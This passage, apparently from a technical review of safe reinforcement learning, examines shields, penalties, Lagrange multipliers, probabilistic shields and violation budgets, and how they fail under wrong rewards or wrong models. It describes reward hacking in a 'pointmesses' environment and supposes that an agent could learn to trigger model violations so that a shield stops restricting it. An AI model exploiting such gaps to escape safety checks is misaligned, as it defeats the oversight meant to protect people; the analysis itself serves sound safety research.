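These formulas also suggest a defence of penalties, because they use the limits of the proxy reward, which designers can read from their own code even if they don't know it contains an error. Recalculating the robot's penalty after the sensor fault would give a value of more than 250, which would deter the crossings again. Nangue Tasse and colleagues automate this recalculation with an algorithm that updates the penalty from the rewards and values the agent has seen so far.

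But a large enough penalty guarantees only that the best-scoring policy is safe, and an agent in training doesn't yet have that policy. In environments with chance, the algorithm of Nangue Tasse and colleagues raises its penalty when the agent accidentally enters unsafe states, so the harm has already happened. Setting a huge penalty at the start can also slow learning, as larger penalties did in their test on a grid with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) gives another reason to filter actions: an agent may still choose a heavily penalised action while exploring, or when conditions differ from those it trained in.

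### Cost limits with a learned price

Constrained reinforcement learning, with its separate cost function $C$ and limit $d$, avoids choosing a penalty by hand. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, define the problem as

$$
\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big]
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big] \le d .
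$$

The limit $d$ applies to a total over time, averaged over runs. If each collision adds 1 to that total and $d$ is 0.01, a policy that collides once in every hundred runs satisfies the constraint, no matter when in the run the collision happens.

A common way to solve such a problem is to subtract the cost from the reward at a price $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and to adjust the price during training:

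$$
\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big) ,
$$

where $J_C$ is the current policy's expected cost and $\eta$ is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation" and warns that the policy violates the constraint while the price is catching up.

The aisle example shows how long that can take. Suppose the robot has ten chances to cross in each run, the limit is 0.05 collisions per run, $\eta$ is 1, and the penalty per collision starts at 0. While the penalty is below 25, the robot gains by crossing and causes 0.2 collisions per run on average. The penalty therefore rises by an average of 0.15 per run, and the robot stops crossing after 167 runs and about 33 collisions. With the faulty sensor, the penalty has to pass 250, which takes 1,667 runs and about 333 collisions.

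Once the robot stops crossing, its expected cost is zero and the penalty falls by 0.05 per run until crossing is worthwhile again. In this simplified example, the robot crosses in about one run out of four. That meets the limit of 0.05 on average but guarantees nothing about any particular run.

When the reward is wrong, a learned penalty has an advantage over a fixed one because it keeps rising until the collision rate falls, even if nobody notices the sensor fault. But it rises only in response to collisions, and the larger the error, the more collisions must occur before the penalty is large enough.

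The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the penalty for violations, can also swing too far in both directions. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, describe these oscillations as typical of the standard training method, and reduce them by making the multiplier respond to the present violation as well as the accumulated total. Some researchers use a neural network to learn a separate multiplier for every state, which comes closer to protection at each moment. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the network makes the oscillations worse and that stable training was still an open problem, for which it proposes a remedy.

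Setting the limit to zero doesn't remove the difficulty either. Nangue Tasse and colleagues set it to zero for the two constrained methods they tested on simulated robots, and report that earlier methods still often violated the safety constraints.

### Experiments with rewards that already penalised violations

Most of the best-known shielding experiments used rewards that already penalised violations, as in the two grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues. The smaller grid, 9 by 9 cells, had four bombs, and the robot was not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The researchers compared a shielded robot with two unshielded ones, one of which received a larger penalty for unsafe actions. The larger penalty did not replace the shield, because the robot that received it never reached the maximum reward, while the other two did.

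The simulated car received a reward for each clockwise step around the block and a penalty for each step the other way. Crashing also led to a penalty and a restart. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. This shows that penalising crashes doesn't ensure safe learning, but the experiment didn't test how either car would behave if crashing were rewarded.

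Two of the experiments had no explicit penalty for violations. In *Seaquest*, the agent trained on the game score, and the shield enforced two rules: the submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it couldn't surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The shielded agent broke neither rule and scored about as well as the unshielded one. However, the score hardly conflicted with the oxygen rule, because a submarine that runs out of oxygen loses a life and the chance to score more. In the water tank experiment, the reward depended on energy consumption. Both agents learned an optimal policy, the shielded one sooner, but Alshiekh and colleagues don't report how often the unshielded agent let the tank overflow or run dry.

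*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates shielding with two drones on a grid. The agent flies one of them to a delivery point and has to avoid buildings and the other drone, which the shield's model treats as an opponent trying to cause a collision. The reward is positive for reaching the goal and negative for violations, with a small deduction for each step. In results averaged over five training runs per method, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but the shielded agent had no violations and learned in a fraction of the time. Because the reward was good enough to teach the unshielded agent to fly safely, the shield's advantage here was faster learning and safety during training.

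More recent work follows the same pattern. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an agent sharing a grid with an adversary never learned to avoid being caught without a shield, but quickly learned to reach the goal with one. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents to play Snake with a reward of 100 for winning and −100 for losing.

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) is closer to a test of a poor reward, though it wasn't designed as one. It checked top-performing trained agents against safety rules for each game, and every learning algorithm produced agents that broke some of the rules, though mostly rarely. A shield that looks a limited number of steps ahead made the agents safer but raised their average scores only slightly. The agents therefore had little score to gain by avoiding the violations that remained after training,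 much like agents trained on a reward with too small a penalty. Because its lookahead is limited, the shield doesn't offer the full guarantee described above.

### An environment that pays for collisions

Hunt and colleagues built one environment, "pointmesses", in which the reward favours breaking the safety specification. The agent earns reward for clearing up messes on its way to a goal, and the specification forbids hitting obstacles. If the agent hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and a random number of new messes appear in its place, which the agent can clear up for more reward. Hunt and colleagues regard exploiting this as reward hacking.

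Agents were trained with and without a guard on this task and three others. The guard is a post-shield whose rules come from a theorem prover, and it replaces an unsafe action with a random safe one. The guarded agents took no unsafe actions in any task. The table gives medians over at least four training runs.

| Task | Unsafe actions without the guard | Final reward without the guard | Final reward with the guard |
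|---|---|---|---|
| Collect some objects, avoid others | 7,500 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow a car at a set distance | 13,983 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal without hitting obstacles | 3,733 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Pointmesses | 3,819 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The guarded agent took zero unsafe actions in pointmesses, as the theory predicts, but the test isn't demanding. Neither agent learned the task well, and the unguarded agent scored slightly worse than the guarded one even though only it could collect the extra messes. It also took about as many unsafe actions as the unguarded agent in the goal-reaching task, where hitting an obstacle ends the episode and earns no reward. The tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but many of the 3,819 unsafe actions in pointmesses may have been accidents rather than attempts to exploit the reward. The experiment shows that the guard stopped an agent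 that could have gained reward from collisions, but not that the agent had learned to seek them out.

No published experiment seems to have tested one shielded task with increasingly wrong rewards, for example by raising the reward for a collision tenfold and then a hundredfold. If all the assumptions hold, the number of violations must stay at zero. The experiment would therefore test the assumptions, because an agent strongly rewarded for colliding might find a blocked camera or an unmodelled movement that an agent with a correct reward would never come across.

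## What is left of the guarantee when some risk is allowed?

An absolute guarantee is possible only if the agent always has at least one safe action, and many real machines don't. Suppose the delivery robot's brakes fail once in 100,000 stops. A model that leaves out this fault is too optimistic. But if the model lets the environment make the brakes fail at any moment, the environment can force a collision from almost anywhere, and the winning region may be empty. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same dilemma for sensors and actuators in general, and suggests the compromise of giving each fault a probability and keeping the overall chance of a violation low.

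A shield that works this way is a *probabilistic shield*. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, give the example of an autonomous taxi whose chance of hitting another car must not exceed 0.5 per cent. Designers compute a probabilistic shield without using the reward, just as they do an absolute one. But it permits some risky actions, and the reward influences how often the agent takes them.

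### The lowest risk still achievable

The model now has to give the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of each next state $s'$. From these probabilities, an algorithm computes two quantities step by step:

$$
\rho_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h-1}(s'), \qquad
V_h(s) =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe},\\
0 & \text{if } h = 0 \text{ and } s \text{ is not unsafe},\\
\min_a \rho_h(s,a) & \text{otherwise.}
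\end{cases}
$$

$V_h(s)$ is the lowest achievable probability of a violation within $h$ steps of state $s$. The risk $\rho_h(s,a)$ is the probability of a violation if the agent takes action $a$ and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if this risk is at most $\varepsilon$, a threshold the designers choose. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the shields in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* allow the least risky ones.

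The horizon $h$ is often finite, because even a very unlikely fault becomes almost certain over unlimited time. For example, $h$ might be the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

In the water tank, the absolute shield forbade opening the valve at 94 litres because the level could rise by 2 litres in each of the next three seconds. Suppose that each second either 1 or 2 litres flow in and either 0 or 1 litre flows out, independently and with equal probability. A rise of 2 litres then has probability 1/4, and three in a row have probability 1/64, about 1.6 per cent. A probabilistic shield with a threshold of 2 per cent allows the valve to open at 94 litres. At 95 litres the risk is 11 per cent, so the valve has to stay closed.

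### How permitted risks add up

The phrase "and then acts as safely as possible" is an assumption about the agent, and nothing in this kind of shield makes it true. Suppose the delivery robot has to get past a busy aisle 20 times in one run. Each time it can go round, which is slow but safe, or cross, with a 5 per cent chance of hitting someone. The threshold is 0.05. The risk of crossing is exactly 0.05, because the robot could go round on every later trip, so the shield allows it. On the next trip the calculation comes out the same, since it looks only at the future. A robot that crosses every time has a total risk of

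$$
1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64 ,
$$

almost 13 times the threshold.

Whether the robot does this depends on its reward. If each crossing saves time worth 0.5, a collision penalty above 10 makes going round the better choice, and the total risk is zero. With a penalty of 5, crossing is worth 0.25 on average, so the robot crosses all 20 times. The total risk under the same shield can therefore be 0 or 0.64, and a wrong reward can lead the robot to the riskiest behaviour the shield permits. An absolute shield prevents this because it permits only zero-risk actions, and the total risk of any number of these is still zero.

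The developers of probabilistic shields know about this problem. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses a small MDP in which the probability of a violation within four steps must not exceed 0.1. A policy meets this limit if it takes a certain risky action at most once. A shield could always allow the action, allow it only if the agent hasn't taken it before, or never allow it. The article's shield always allows it, and the article acknowledges that the agent may then take it at every step and break the limit. Never allowing such actions would, in other MDPs, block every action even though safe policies exist. Tracking past risks tends to make a shield conservative and hard to compute, and restricts the agent because of dangers it has already survived.

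That last reason is fair for an agent that rarely takes risks. Crossing the aisle once without incident doesn't make a robot more dangerous on its next trip. But if the reward favours crossing, the robot will take the same risk on every trip, and the people in the aisle care about the total risk.

Lowering the threshold reduces the total risk but makes the shield more restrictive. To keep the total risk of 20 crossings within 0.05, the shield could allow a risk of at most about 0.0026 per crossing. With that threshold, it would never let the robot cross this aisle, even though a single crossing would stay within the 0.05 limit.

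Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold instead, because in some states every action is risky and a fixed threshold would rule them all out. Their *δ-shield* allows action $a$ if

$$
\delta \cdot \rho(s,a) \le \min_{a'} \rho(s,a') ,
$$

where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. At $\delta = 0.5$ an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. At $\delta = 1$ the shield allows only the safest actions, and at $\delta = 0$ it blocks nothing.

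Heck and colleagues prove that δ-shields guarantee neither strong safety nor *weak safety*. Strong safety requires every shielded policy to stay within the limit. Weak safety requires only that the choices made so far in a run could still belong to some policy that meets the limit. A single decision is enough to prove both results. Suppose the limit is 0.1, the safest action has a risk of 0.1, and another action has a risk of 0.15. With $\delta = 0.5$ the shield allows the riskier action, because half of 0.15 is less than 0.1. Once the agent takes that action, no later choice can bring its risk back within the limit.

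A $\delta$-shield can also be too strict. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk for every $\delta$ above 0, even where no policy could exceed the limit.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* says its shields provably enforce the chosen threshold. This is correct when each action is judged separately, by the lowest risk achievable after it. Over a whole run, the claim can fail whenever the threshold is above zero, as the aisle example shows.

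### Two demonstrations with penalties for violations

In 2025, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrated probabilistic shields on a drone that delivers a package in windy weather and must not crash into a building. Each grid cell has its own wind direction, and the wind displaces the drone in that direction with a probability of 5 per cent. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

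Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest and narrowest route, with a relatively high risk of a crash. At thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. At a threshold of 0, it had to fly around the buildings, which took longer and lowered its final reward. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. The two shields that allowed some risk also produced faster learning and higher rewards than either no shield or the zero-risk shield, so allowing a small risk can be worthwhile.

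The 2026 experiments in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* use MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving opponents. In the lava task, an agent on a slippery tile slips north or south with a probability of 0.1. The shields had thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 with no time limit, and they kept the agent a minimum distance from the lava. The agent still slipped into the lava a few times, as one should expect with a probabilistic guarantee. If each training episode had a risk of 0.001, a thousand episodes would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation. In the other task, an adversary patrols a fixed route. The shield there had a threshold of 0 and was computed as if the adversary made the worst possible moves, so no permitted risk could accumulate.

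The rewards in both demonstrations penalised violations, so the agents had a reason not to take every allowed risk. The experiments therefore don't show how far the total could rise under a reward that favoured those risks.

### Why no ordinary shield can be both safe and fully permissive

An absolute shield prevents every violation and never interferes with a policy that was already safe. Heck and colleagues show that a probabilistic shield cannot always meet the two corresponding requirements, strong safety and *strong permissiveness*. Strong permissiveness means that if a policy meets the risk limit by itself, the shield changes none of its choices. They prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with only five states in which no shield satisfies both.

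For a limit of 0.5, the five states can be a start, a north corridor, a south corridor, a collision and a safe finish. From the start, chance sends the robot into one corridor or the other with equal probability. In each corridor the robot can go slowly, which takes it to the finish, or fast, which is certain to cause a collision. The proof compares three policies:

| Policy | In the north corridor | In the south corridor | Total risk |
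|---|---|---|---|
| Fast in the north only | Collision | Finish | 0.5 |
| Fast in the south only | Finish | Collision | 0.5 |
| Fast in both | Collision | Collision | 1 |

The policy that goes fast only in the north corridor meets the limit, so a strongly permissive shield has to let the robot go fast there. By the same argument, the shield has to let the robot go fast in the south corridor. But the shield receives only the history of the present run and the agent's current choice, so in the north corridor it can't distinguish an agent that would go fast in both corridors from one that would go fast only there. The shield therefore lets an agent that always goes fast do so in either corridor, and the total risk is 1.

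The argument extends to other limits if we add chance events at the start. For a limit of 0.1, suppose 5 per cent of runs end in a violation whatever the robot does, 10 per cent reach the two corridors, and the rest finish safely. The total risk of a violation is then at most 0.1 exactly when the risk among the runs that reach the corridors is at most 0.5.

The difficulty disappears when the risk limit is 0, because every branch must then be free of risk and the shield can check each corridor separately. A limit above 0 is shared across the branches, so the risk allowed in the north corridor depends on what the agent would have done in the south. A reward function that rewards speed and omits collisions produces the policy that is fast in both corridors.

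### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since a shield can't have both properties in full, Heck and colleagues construct several that keep one of them. Their *optimistic shield* assumes that in every branch the agent didn't enter, it would have acted as safely as possible. For an agent without random choices, the shield adds up the extra risk along the actual path:

$$
\sum_{k} p_k \big(\rho(s_k,a_k) - V(s_k)\big) ,
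$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of reaching step $k$ by this path, and $\rho$ and $V$ have no time limit. As long as the sum is no larger than the overall limit minus $V(s_0)$, the lowest achievable risk at the start, the agent can do as it likes. After that, only the safest actions remain. This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it isn't strongly safe. In either corridor the extra risk is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is within the limit, so the robot can go fast in both.

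The *pessimistic shield* assumes the most dangerous behaviour in the branches that the agent didn't enter. It allows a risky action only once the agent has acted safely enough to keep the total risk within the limit even under that assumption. It is strongly safe, but in the corridor example it forbids going fast in either corridor.

The optimistic and pessimistic shields also differ when there are no alternative branches. Suppose a path has three steps. The last has an unavoidable risk of 10 per cent, and each of the first two offers a shortcut with its own 10 per cent risk. Taking one shortcut makes the total risk 19 per cent, and taking both makes it 27.1 per cent. If the limit is 20 per cent, the optimistic shield allows the first shortcut and then blocks the second. The pessimistic shield blocks the first, because the agent might go on to take both, and then allows the second.

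A *saturated shield* is strongly safe, and allowing any additional policy would make it lose that property. In the corridor example, one saturated shield lets the robot go fast only in the north, and another lets it go fast only in the south. Neither is more permissive than the other, so choosing which risk to allow requires a criterion outside the safety specification.

Heck and colleagues use the agent's own behaviour to decide which risks the shield permits. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then consider choices the agent has made or tried to make, one at a time. They add a choice if even the most dangerous policy allowed by the enlarged shield would stay within the risk limit. The list of choices can come from old logs (the *offline* version) or grow after every episode (the *online* version). The order matters, since an early choice may use up the allowance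 that a later one needs. An agent with a wrong reward can therefore influence which risks the shield permits, but it can't push the total risk above the limit.

The online version must not update the shield in the middle of an episode. If it did, a robot in the north corridor could get permission to go fast there in one episode, and a robot in the south corridor could get permission to go fast there in another. Each permission would come from a shield that hadn't yet granted the other, so the total risk would again be 1.

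The experiments cover a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone deliveries and a battery-management task. One agent, called "greedy", optimises the task reward and ignores safety, much like an agent whose designers left a harm out of the reward. The table gives its results for the smaller drone task, where its risk without a shield was 0.240. The additive δ-shield compares risks by their difference instead of their ratio.

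| Shield | Risk at a limit of 0.05 | Choices allowed | Risk at a limit of 0.2 | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.000 | 20.7% | 0.000 | 20.7% |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.001 | 21.1% | 0.240 | 100% |
| Optimistic | 0.234 | 81.3% | 0.242 | 100% |
| Pessimistic | 0.000 | 20.7% | 0.000 | 20.7% |
| Online | 0.049 | 25.4% | 0.160 | 53.8% |
| Offline | 0.050 | 25.9% | 0.200 | 65.6% |

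The results for the optimistic, pessimistic and online shields come from simulations, so small differences don't mean much. The additive δ-shield was almost as strict as the absolute shield at the lower limit and had no effect at the higher limit. In the battery task it allowed every choice at all three limits tested, and the greedy agent's risk stayed at 0.479 even with a limit of 0.01. The pessimistic shield allowed no more than the absolute shield. The online and offline shields stayed within the limit and allowed more choices, and even the slowest handled about 700 decisions per second.

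With the offline shield, the greedy agent's risk was 0.050 under a limit of 0.05 and 0.200 under a limit of 0.2, so it used the whole allowance. Heck and colleagues also tested a "timid" agent, trained on a reward modified to favour safe choices. Its risk with an offline shield was 0.011 under both limits. The limit held for both agents, but the greedy agent, which disregarded safety, took far more of the permitted risk. This is the closest these experiments come to testing different rewards behind the same type of shield, though the comparison isn't perfectly controlled because each offline shield came from its own agent's logs.

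### Making the agent divide a violation budget

An ordinary shield in the north corridor can't know what the agent would have done in the south. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by making the agent commit itself in advance. Each state comes with a *violation budget* $q$, the highest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur from there. At the start, $q$ equals the limit $p$ for the whole run. Whenever the agent chooses an action $a$, it also assigns a budget $q'(s')$ to every possible next state. For a single action, the shield requires

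$$
\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q'(s') \le q
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
q'(s') \ge V(s') \text{ for every } s' .
$$

The condition on the left requires that the new budgets, weighted by their probabilities, not exceed the present budget. The condition on the right requires each state's budget to be at least the lowest risk achievable there, since the agent couldn't keep to a lower one. If the agent chooses between actions at random, the average over those actions must stay within $q$.

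These rules limit the total risk under any reward. An unsafe state has $V = 1$, so its budget must be 1. The average budget over all possible runs starts at $p$ and never rises. If a fraction $r$ of runs reached an unsafe state, those runs alone would contribute $r$ to the average, so $r$ can't be larger than $p$.

In the corridor example, an agent that plans to go fast only in the north assigns a budget of 1 to the north and 0 to the south. The average is 0.5, which the shield accepts. To go fast only in the south, the agent does the reverse. To go fast in both, it would have to assign 1 to each, which the shield rejects before the robot enters either corridor. The shield doesn't rely on the agent to follow its plan. If the agent assigns 0 to the south corridor and ends up there, it can only go slowly.

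*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which extends the method to models with uncertain probabilities, proves under mild assumptions that the shield allows all safe policies and no others. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which applies to shields that receive only the history and the agent's current choice. Here the agent also declares how much risk it plans to take in branches it may never visit. Designers can't simply put such a shield in front of a finished agent, because the agent has to output risk budgets as well as actions. For the shield to leave an existing policy unchanged, someone would first have to calculate the policy's risk in every branch.

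A budget also prevents the robot from making 20 crossings with a total collision risk of 0.64. Suppose the limit for the whole run is 0.1. To cross once, the robot must assign a budget of 1 to a collision, which has probability 0.05 and so uses 0.05 of the total. If it crosses safely, its budget can be (0.1 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.053. After a second safe crossing, about 0.003 is left. The robot can't cross a third time with certainty, but it can cross with a probability of about 1 in 18. The first two crossings have a total risk of 0.0975, just under the limit. However large the reward for crossing, the robot has to go round on almost all the remaining trips.

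The shield's values of $V$ must not underestimate the true risk. The usual algorithm, value iteration, approaches the true risk from below, so stopping it early makes states look safer than they are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use variants that compute an upper bound. *ProSh* (2025) applies risk budgets where no model is available, but its budget limits an expected discounted cost, so later violations count for less. The budgets for the next step also match the current one only approximately.

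Even with an exact model, the limit applies to a single run. If each delivery counts as a separate run with a limit of 0.05, and the agent takes all the risk allowed each time, 20 deliveries again have a 64 per cent chance of at least one collision. Designers therefore have to decide whether the limit covers one delivery, a working day or the robot's whole service life. If the same limit covers a longer period, the agent can take far less risk on each trip.

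## What happens when the model of the environment is wrong?

The violation budget limited the delivery robot to two certain crossings on the assumption that each has a 5 per cent risk of collision. If the true risk is 10 per cent, two crossings have a total risk of 19 per cent, nearly twice the limit of 0.1, and the shield's own calculation would not reveal this. Absolute shields depend on their models too. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), warn that even the best models of physical systems are incomplete, because detailed ones are expensive to build and often too complex to verify.

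### Four kinds of error

A model can omit a possible event. If the robot's model includes only people who arrive through the corridors, the shield treats the cell in front of the lift as safe even though someone could step out. An absolute shield uses the model only to determine what can happen, so a missing event can break its guarantee.

A model can also include the right events but with the wrong probabilities, such as 5 per cent for an event that happens 10 per cent of the time. This error affects only probabilistic shields.

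The sensors can report the wrong label for the current situation. Even if the model is perfect, the shield then looks up the allowed actions for a state the robot isn't in. The environment can also change after the designers have built an accurate model, for example when a new tenant moves in and the corridors fill up.

These model errors differ from a missing safety rule. Even with a perfect model of the building, a shield won't protect the vase if its specification doesn't mention the vase.

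### Once the model fails, the shield may stop restricting anything

In the tank's game, departures from the model count as wins for the agent. Alshiekh and colleagues build this rule into the definition of a safe game state:

$$
F^g = (F \times Q_M)\;\cup\;\big(Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)\big)
$$

Here $Q$ is the set of states of the specification automaton, and $F$ contains the states in which no rule has been broken. $Q_M$ and $F_M$ are the corresponding sets for the model automaton, so a state in $Q_M \setminus F_M$ means that the observed behaviour no longer fits the model. The right-hand part of the union covers every such case, even if the tank has already overflowed. Alshiekh and colleagues call the single state that represents all these cases the "paradise state".

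The rule makes sense for solving the game. Without it, the opponent could win by letting the level jump from 10 litres to 100 in a second, and there might be no winning region left. But a running shield allows every action that is certain to lead to a winning state. The paradise state is winning, and every action there leads back to it, so the shield allows all actions from then on.

Suppose the tank is at 50 litres and a burst pipe adds 5 litres in one second, although the model permits a rise of at most 2. From then on the shield allows the agent to open the valve at 99 litres or switch it every second, even if the pipe closes again and the tank behaves exactly as modelled. The correctness proof still holds, because it covers only runs that stay within the model.

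An engineer could avoid this by restarting the shield from the game state that matches the current water level and valve history. If that state is in the winning region, the guarantee holds again as long as the environment behaves as modeled. The original construction does not include this restart.

If the reward is also wrong, training could teach the agent to cause the very model violations that stop the shield from restricting it. Suppose the delivery robot slides two cells when it turns sharply on a polished floor, but the model allows only one. After a slide, the shield no longer keeps the robot out of occupied cells, so it delivers faster, and a reward for speed would reinforce the sharp turn. The proof does not rule this out, although no published experiment seems to have tested for it.

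### Checking the model at every step

The method in Fulton and Platzer's 2018 paper, *justified speculative control*, tests continually whether the model still fits. They start from a model and a controller that a theorem prover has verified together, and derive two conditions that a computer can check quickly. The *model monitor* $MM(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t)$ is true if the model can explain the latest transition. The *controller monitor* $CM(s_t,a)$ is true if the verified controller could choose action $a$ now. With $A$ as the full set of actions, the agent may choose from

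$$
\nabla_t =
\begin{cases}
\{\,a \in A : CM(s_t,a)\,\} & \text{if } MM(s_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t) \text{ is true},\\
A & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

One example is a car that either accelerates at a fixed rate or coasts. Suppose it is travelling at 10 metres per second and its fixed rate is 2 metres per second squared. In the model, after one second it must either have reached 12 metres per second and moved 11 metres, or still be at 10 metres per second and have moved 10 metres. A car on gravel that reaches only 11 metres per second matches neither outcome, so the model monitor becomes false.

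The agent may then take any action, as in the paradise state, but here the check is repeated at every step, and the restrictions return as soon as a transition fits the model. The guarantee may not return, because the proof requires the model monitor to have been true throughout. For example, a car that has skidded to within two metres of a wall at 20 metres per second may obey the modelled physics again, but it can't stop in time.

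False alarms are also more serious here than usual. Fulton and Platzer note that some monitors are conservative and reject transitions the model allows. Under their rule, each false alarm lifts the restrictions for a step.

While the restrictions are lifted, the agent follows the policy it learned from the reward. Fulton and Platzer therefore add a second reward signal. They convert the monitor's yes-or-no output into a number and reward the agent for returning to situations that the model describes. In their experiments with a simple cruise-control system, this reduced the number of unsafe states outside the model, though they call the results preliminary. Protection outside the model still depends on a well-written reward.

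### Braking as a fallback

A simpler response to a failed model is to switch to a fixed action such as braking. This helps when the reward is wrong, because the designers choose the action and the proxy reward does not influence it. The sliding robot would also lose time when it triggered the fallback, rather than gain freedom, so training would be less likely to reinforce the slide.

But the fallback has to be safe under the very conditions that made the model fail. A robot moving at speed $v$ with braking deceleration $B$ needs a distance of

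$$
\frac{v^2}{2B}
$$

to stop. At 2 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that is 1 metre. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the robot needs 2 metres, and braking at 1.5 metres from a person is too late. A monitor that notices the wet floor only when the robot first brakes can't restore the missing half-metre.

Some machines have no harmless emergency action. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a robot that stops in a fire door blocks the exit. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* that a trusted recovery controller or emergency action may be unrealistic or undesirable in many physical systems. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a research laboratory, describes another problem. Its engineers worked on a verified "watchdog" controller that keeps experimental aircraft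 inside a test range, and recognised that the watchdog and the main controller could interfere with each other and prevent progress towards the goal.

### Acting safely under several models

Designers can avoid relying on one model if they know roughly how it might be wrong. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with a set $M$ of candidate models, each with its own safety proof. The agent may take only actions that are safe under every candidate. After each step, the algorithm removes the models that can't explain what happened:

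$$
M \leftarrow \{\, m \in M : m \text{ explains } (s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t)\,\},
\qquad
\nabla_t = \{\, a : a \text{ is safe under every } m \in M \,\}.
$$

For the robot, one candidate model could describe a dry floor, where the stopping distance is 1 metre, and another a wet floor, where it is 2 metres. The robot keeps 2 metres away from people until it has braked once somewhere empty. If it stopped within 1 metre, the algorithm rules out the wet-floor model and the robot may go closer. An extended version of the algorithm favours safe actions that distinguish the models. It is certain to find the right model eventually, provided that in every state some safe action can expose each wrong one.

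Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a cruise control task in which an unknown factor scaled the car's acceleration. The factor changed only between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations, and it had 204 fewer crashes and a higher total reward than justified speculative control. This is strong evidence that using several models is better than using one model with a monitor, at least when the designers expected that kind of error.

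The proof requires one of the candidate models to be accurate. If none is, the algorithm may eventually remove them all. Every action then counts as safe under "every model in $M$" because $M$ is empty, so the algorithm as published would allow all actions, leaving the agent as unrestricted as in the paradise state. A programmer can easily test for an empty set and brake instead, but that fallback then has to work.

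### Wrong labels can look like normal behaviour

A monitor does little against a sensor error that fits the model. Suppose the tank's sensor reads 2 litres too low. At a true level of 95 litres it shows 93, and the shield lets the agent open the valve. If the inflow is at its maximum and nothing flows out, the reading climbs to 99 over the next three seconds, which fits the model and stays below the limit, but by then the true level has reached 101 litres and the tank has overflowed.

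The original proof permits this. Alshiekh and colleagues use a function $f$ to translate each real state into a label, and prove that the sequence of labels and actions

$$
f(s_0)\,a_0\,f(s_1)\,a_1\ldots
$$

satisfies the specification. The proof concerns what actually happens in the tank only if $f$ is right. In their experiments, as in most early work on formally safe reinforcement learning, people designed the symbolic states by hand, an approach Hunt and colleagues consider a major drawback.

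As with the camera-based guard, designers can leave room for an error of known size. If a sensor may be wrong by up to 2 litres, the shield must forbid opening the valve at readings above 91 instead of 93. The 2019 paper includes a tool that adds such an error term to the equations and updates the controller and its proof to match.

A safety margin in litres or metres can't correct a misclassification, such as a person mistaken for a rubbish bin. Fulton and Platzer suggest keeping several candidate models, in which the object is static, moves in a straight line or moves back and forth. A person who stands still fits both the static model and the moving ones, so the robot has to allow for movement until the evidence rules it out. An object that the sensors miss completely is harder to handle, because the robot has no object to apply the candidate models to. Shields for partial observation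 deal with information that the designers know is missing, but here the shield receives a definite, false report that the cell is empty.

### What 100 trials without an accident show

Designers often estimate probabilities by counting. Suppose the robot takes a shortcut 100 times in testing and never hits anyone. The observed frequency of collisions, 0 out of 100, is a *point estimate* of the risk, and a shield that uses it would treat the shortcut as perfectly safe.

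A more careful method asks how high the risk could be without making such a clean record implausible. If the true risk is $u$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a collision is $(1-u)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $u$ at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

$$
(1-u)^n = 0.05,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.
$$

For $n = 100$, the bound is about 0.03. The robot needs 299 clean trials to show, at this level of confidence, that the risk is at most 0.01.

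Now suppose the true risk is 0.02. A clean record of 100 trials isn't even unusual, with a probability of 13 per cent. If the reward then draws the agent to the shortcut 200 times, the chance of at least one collision is

$$
1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.98 .
$$

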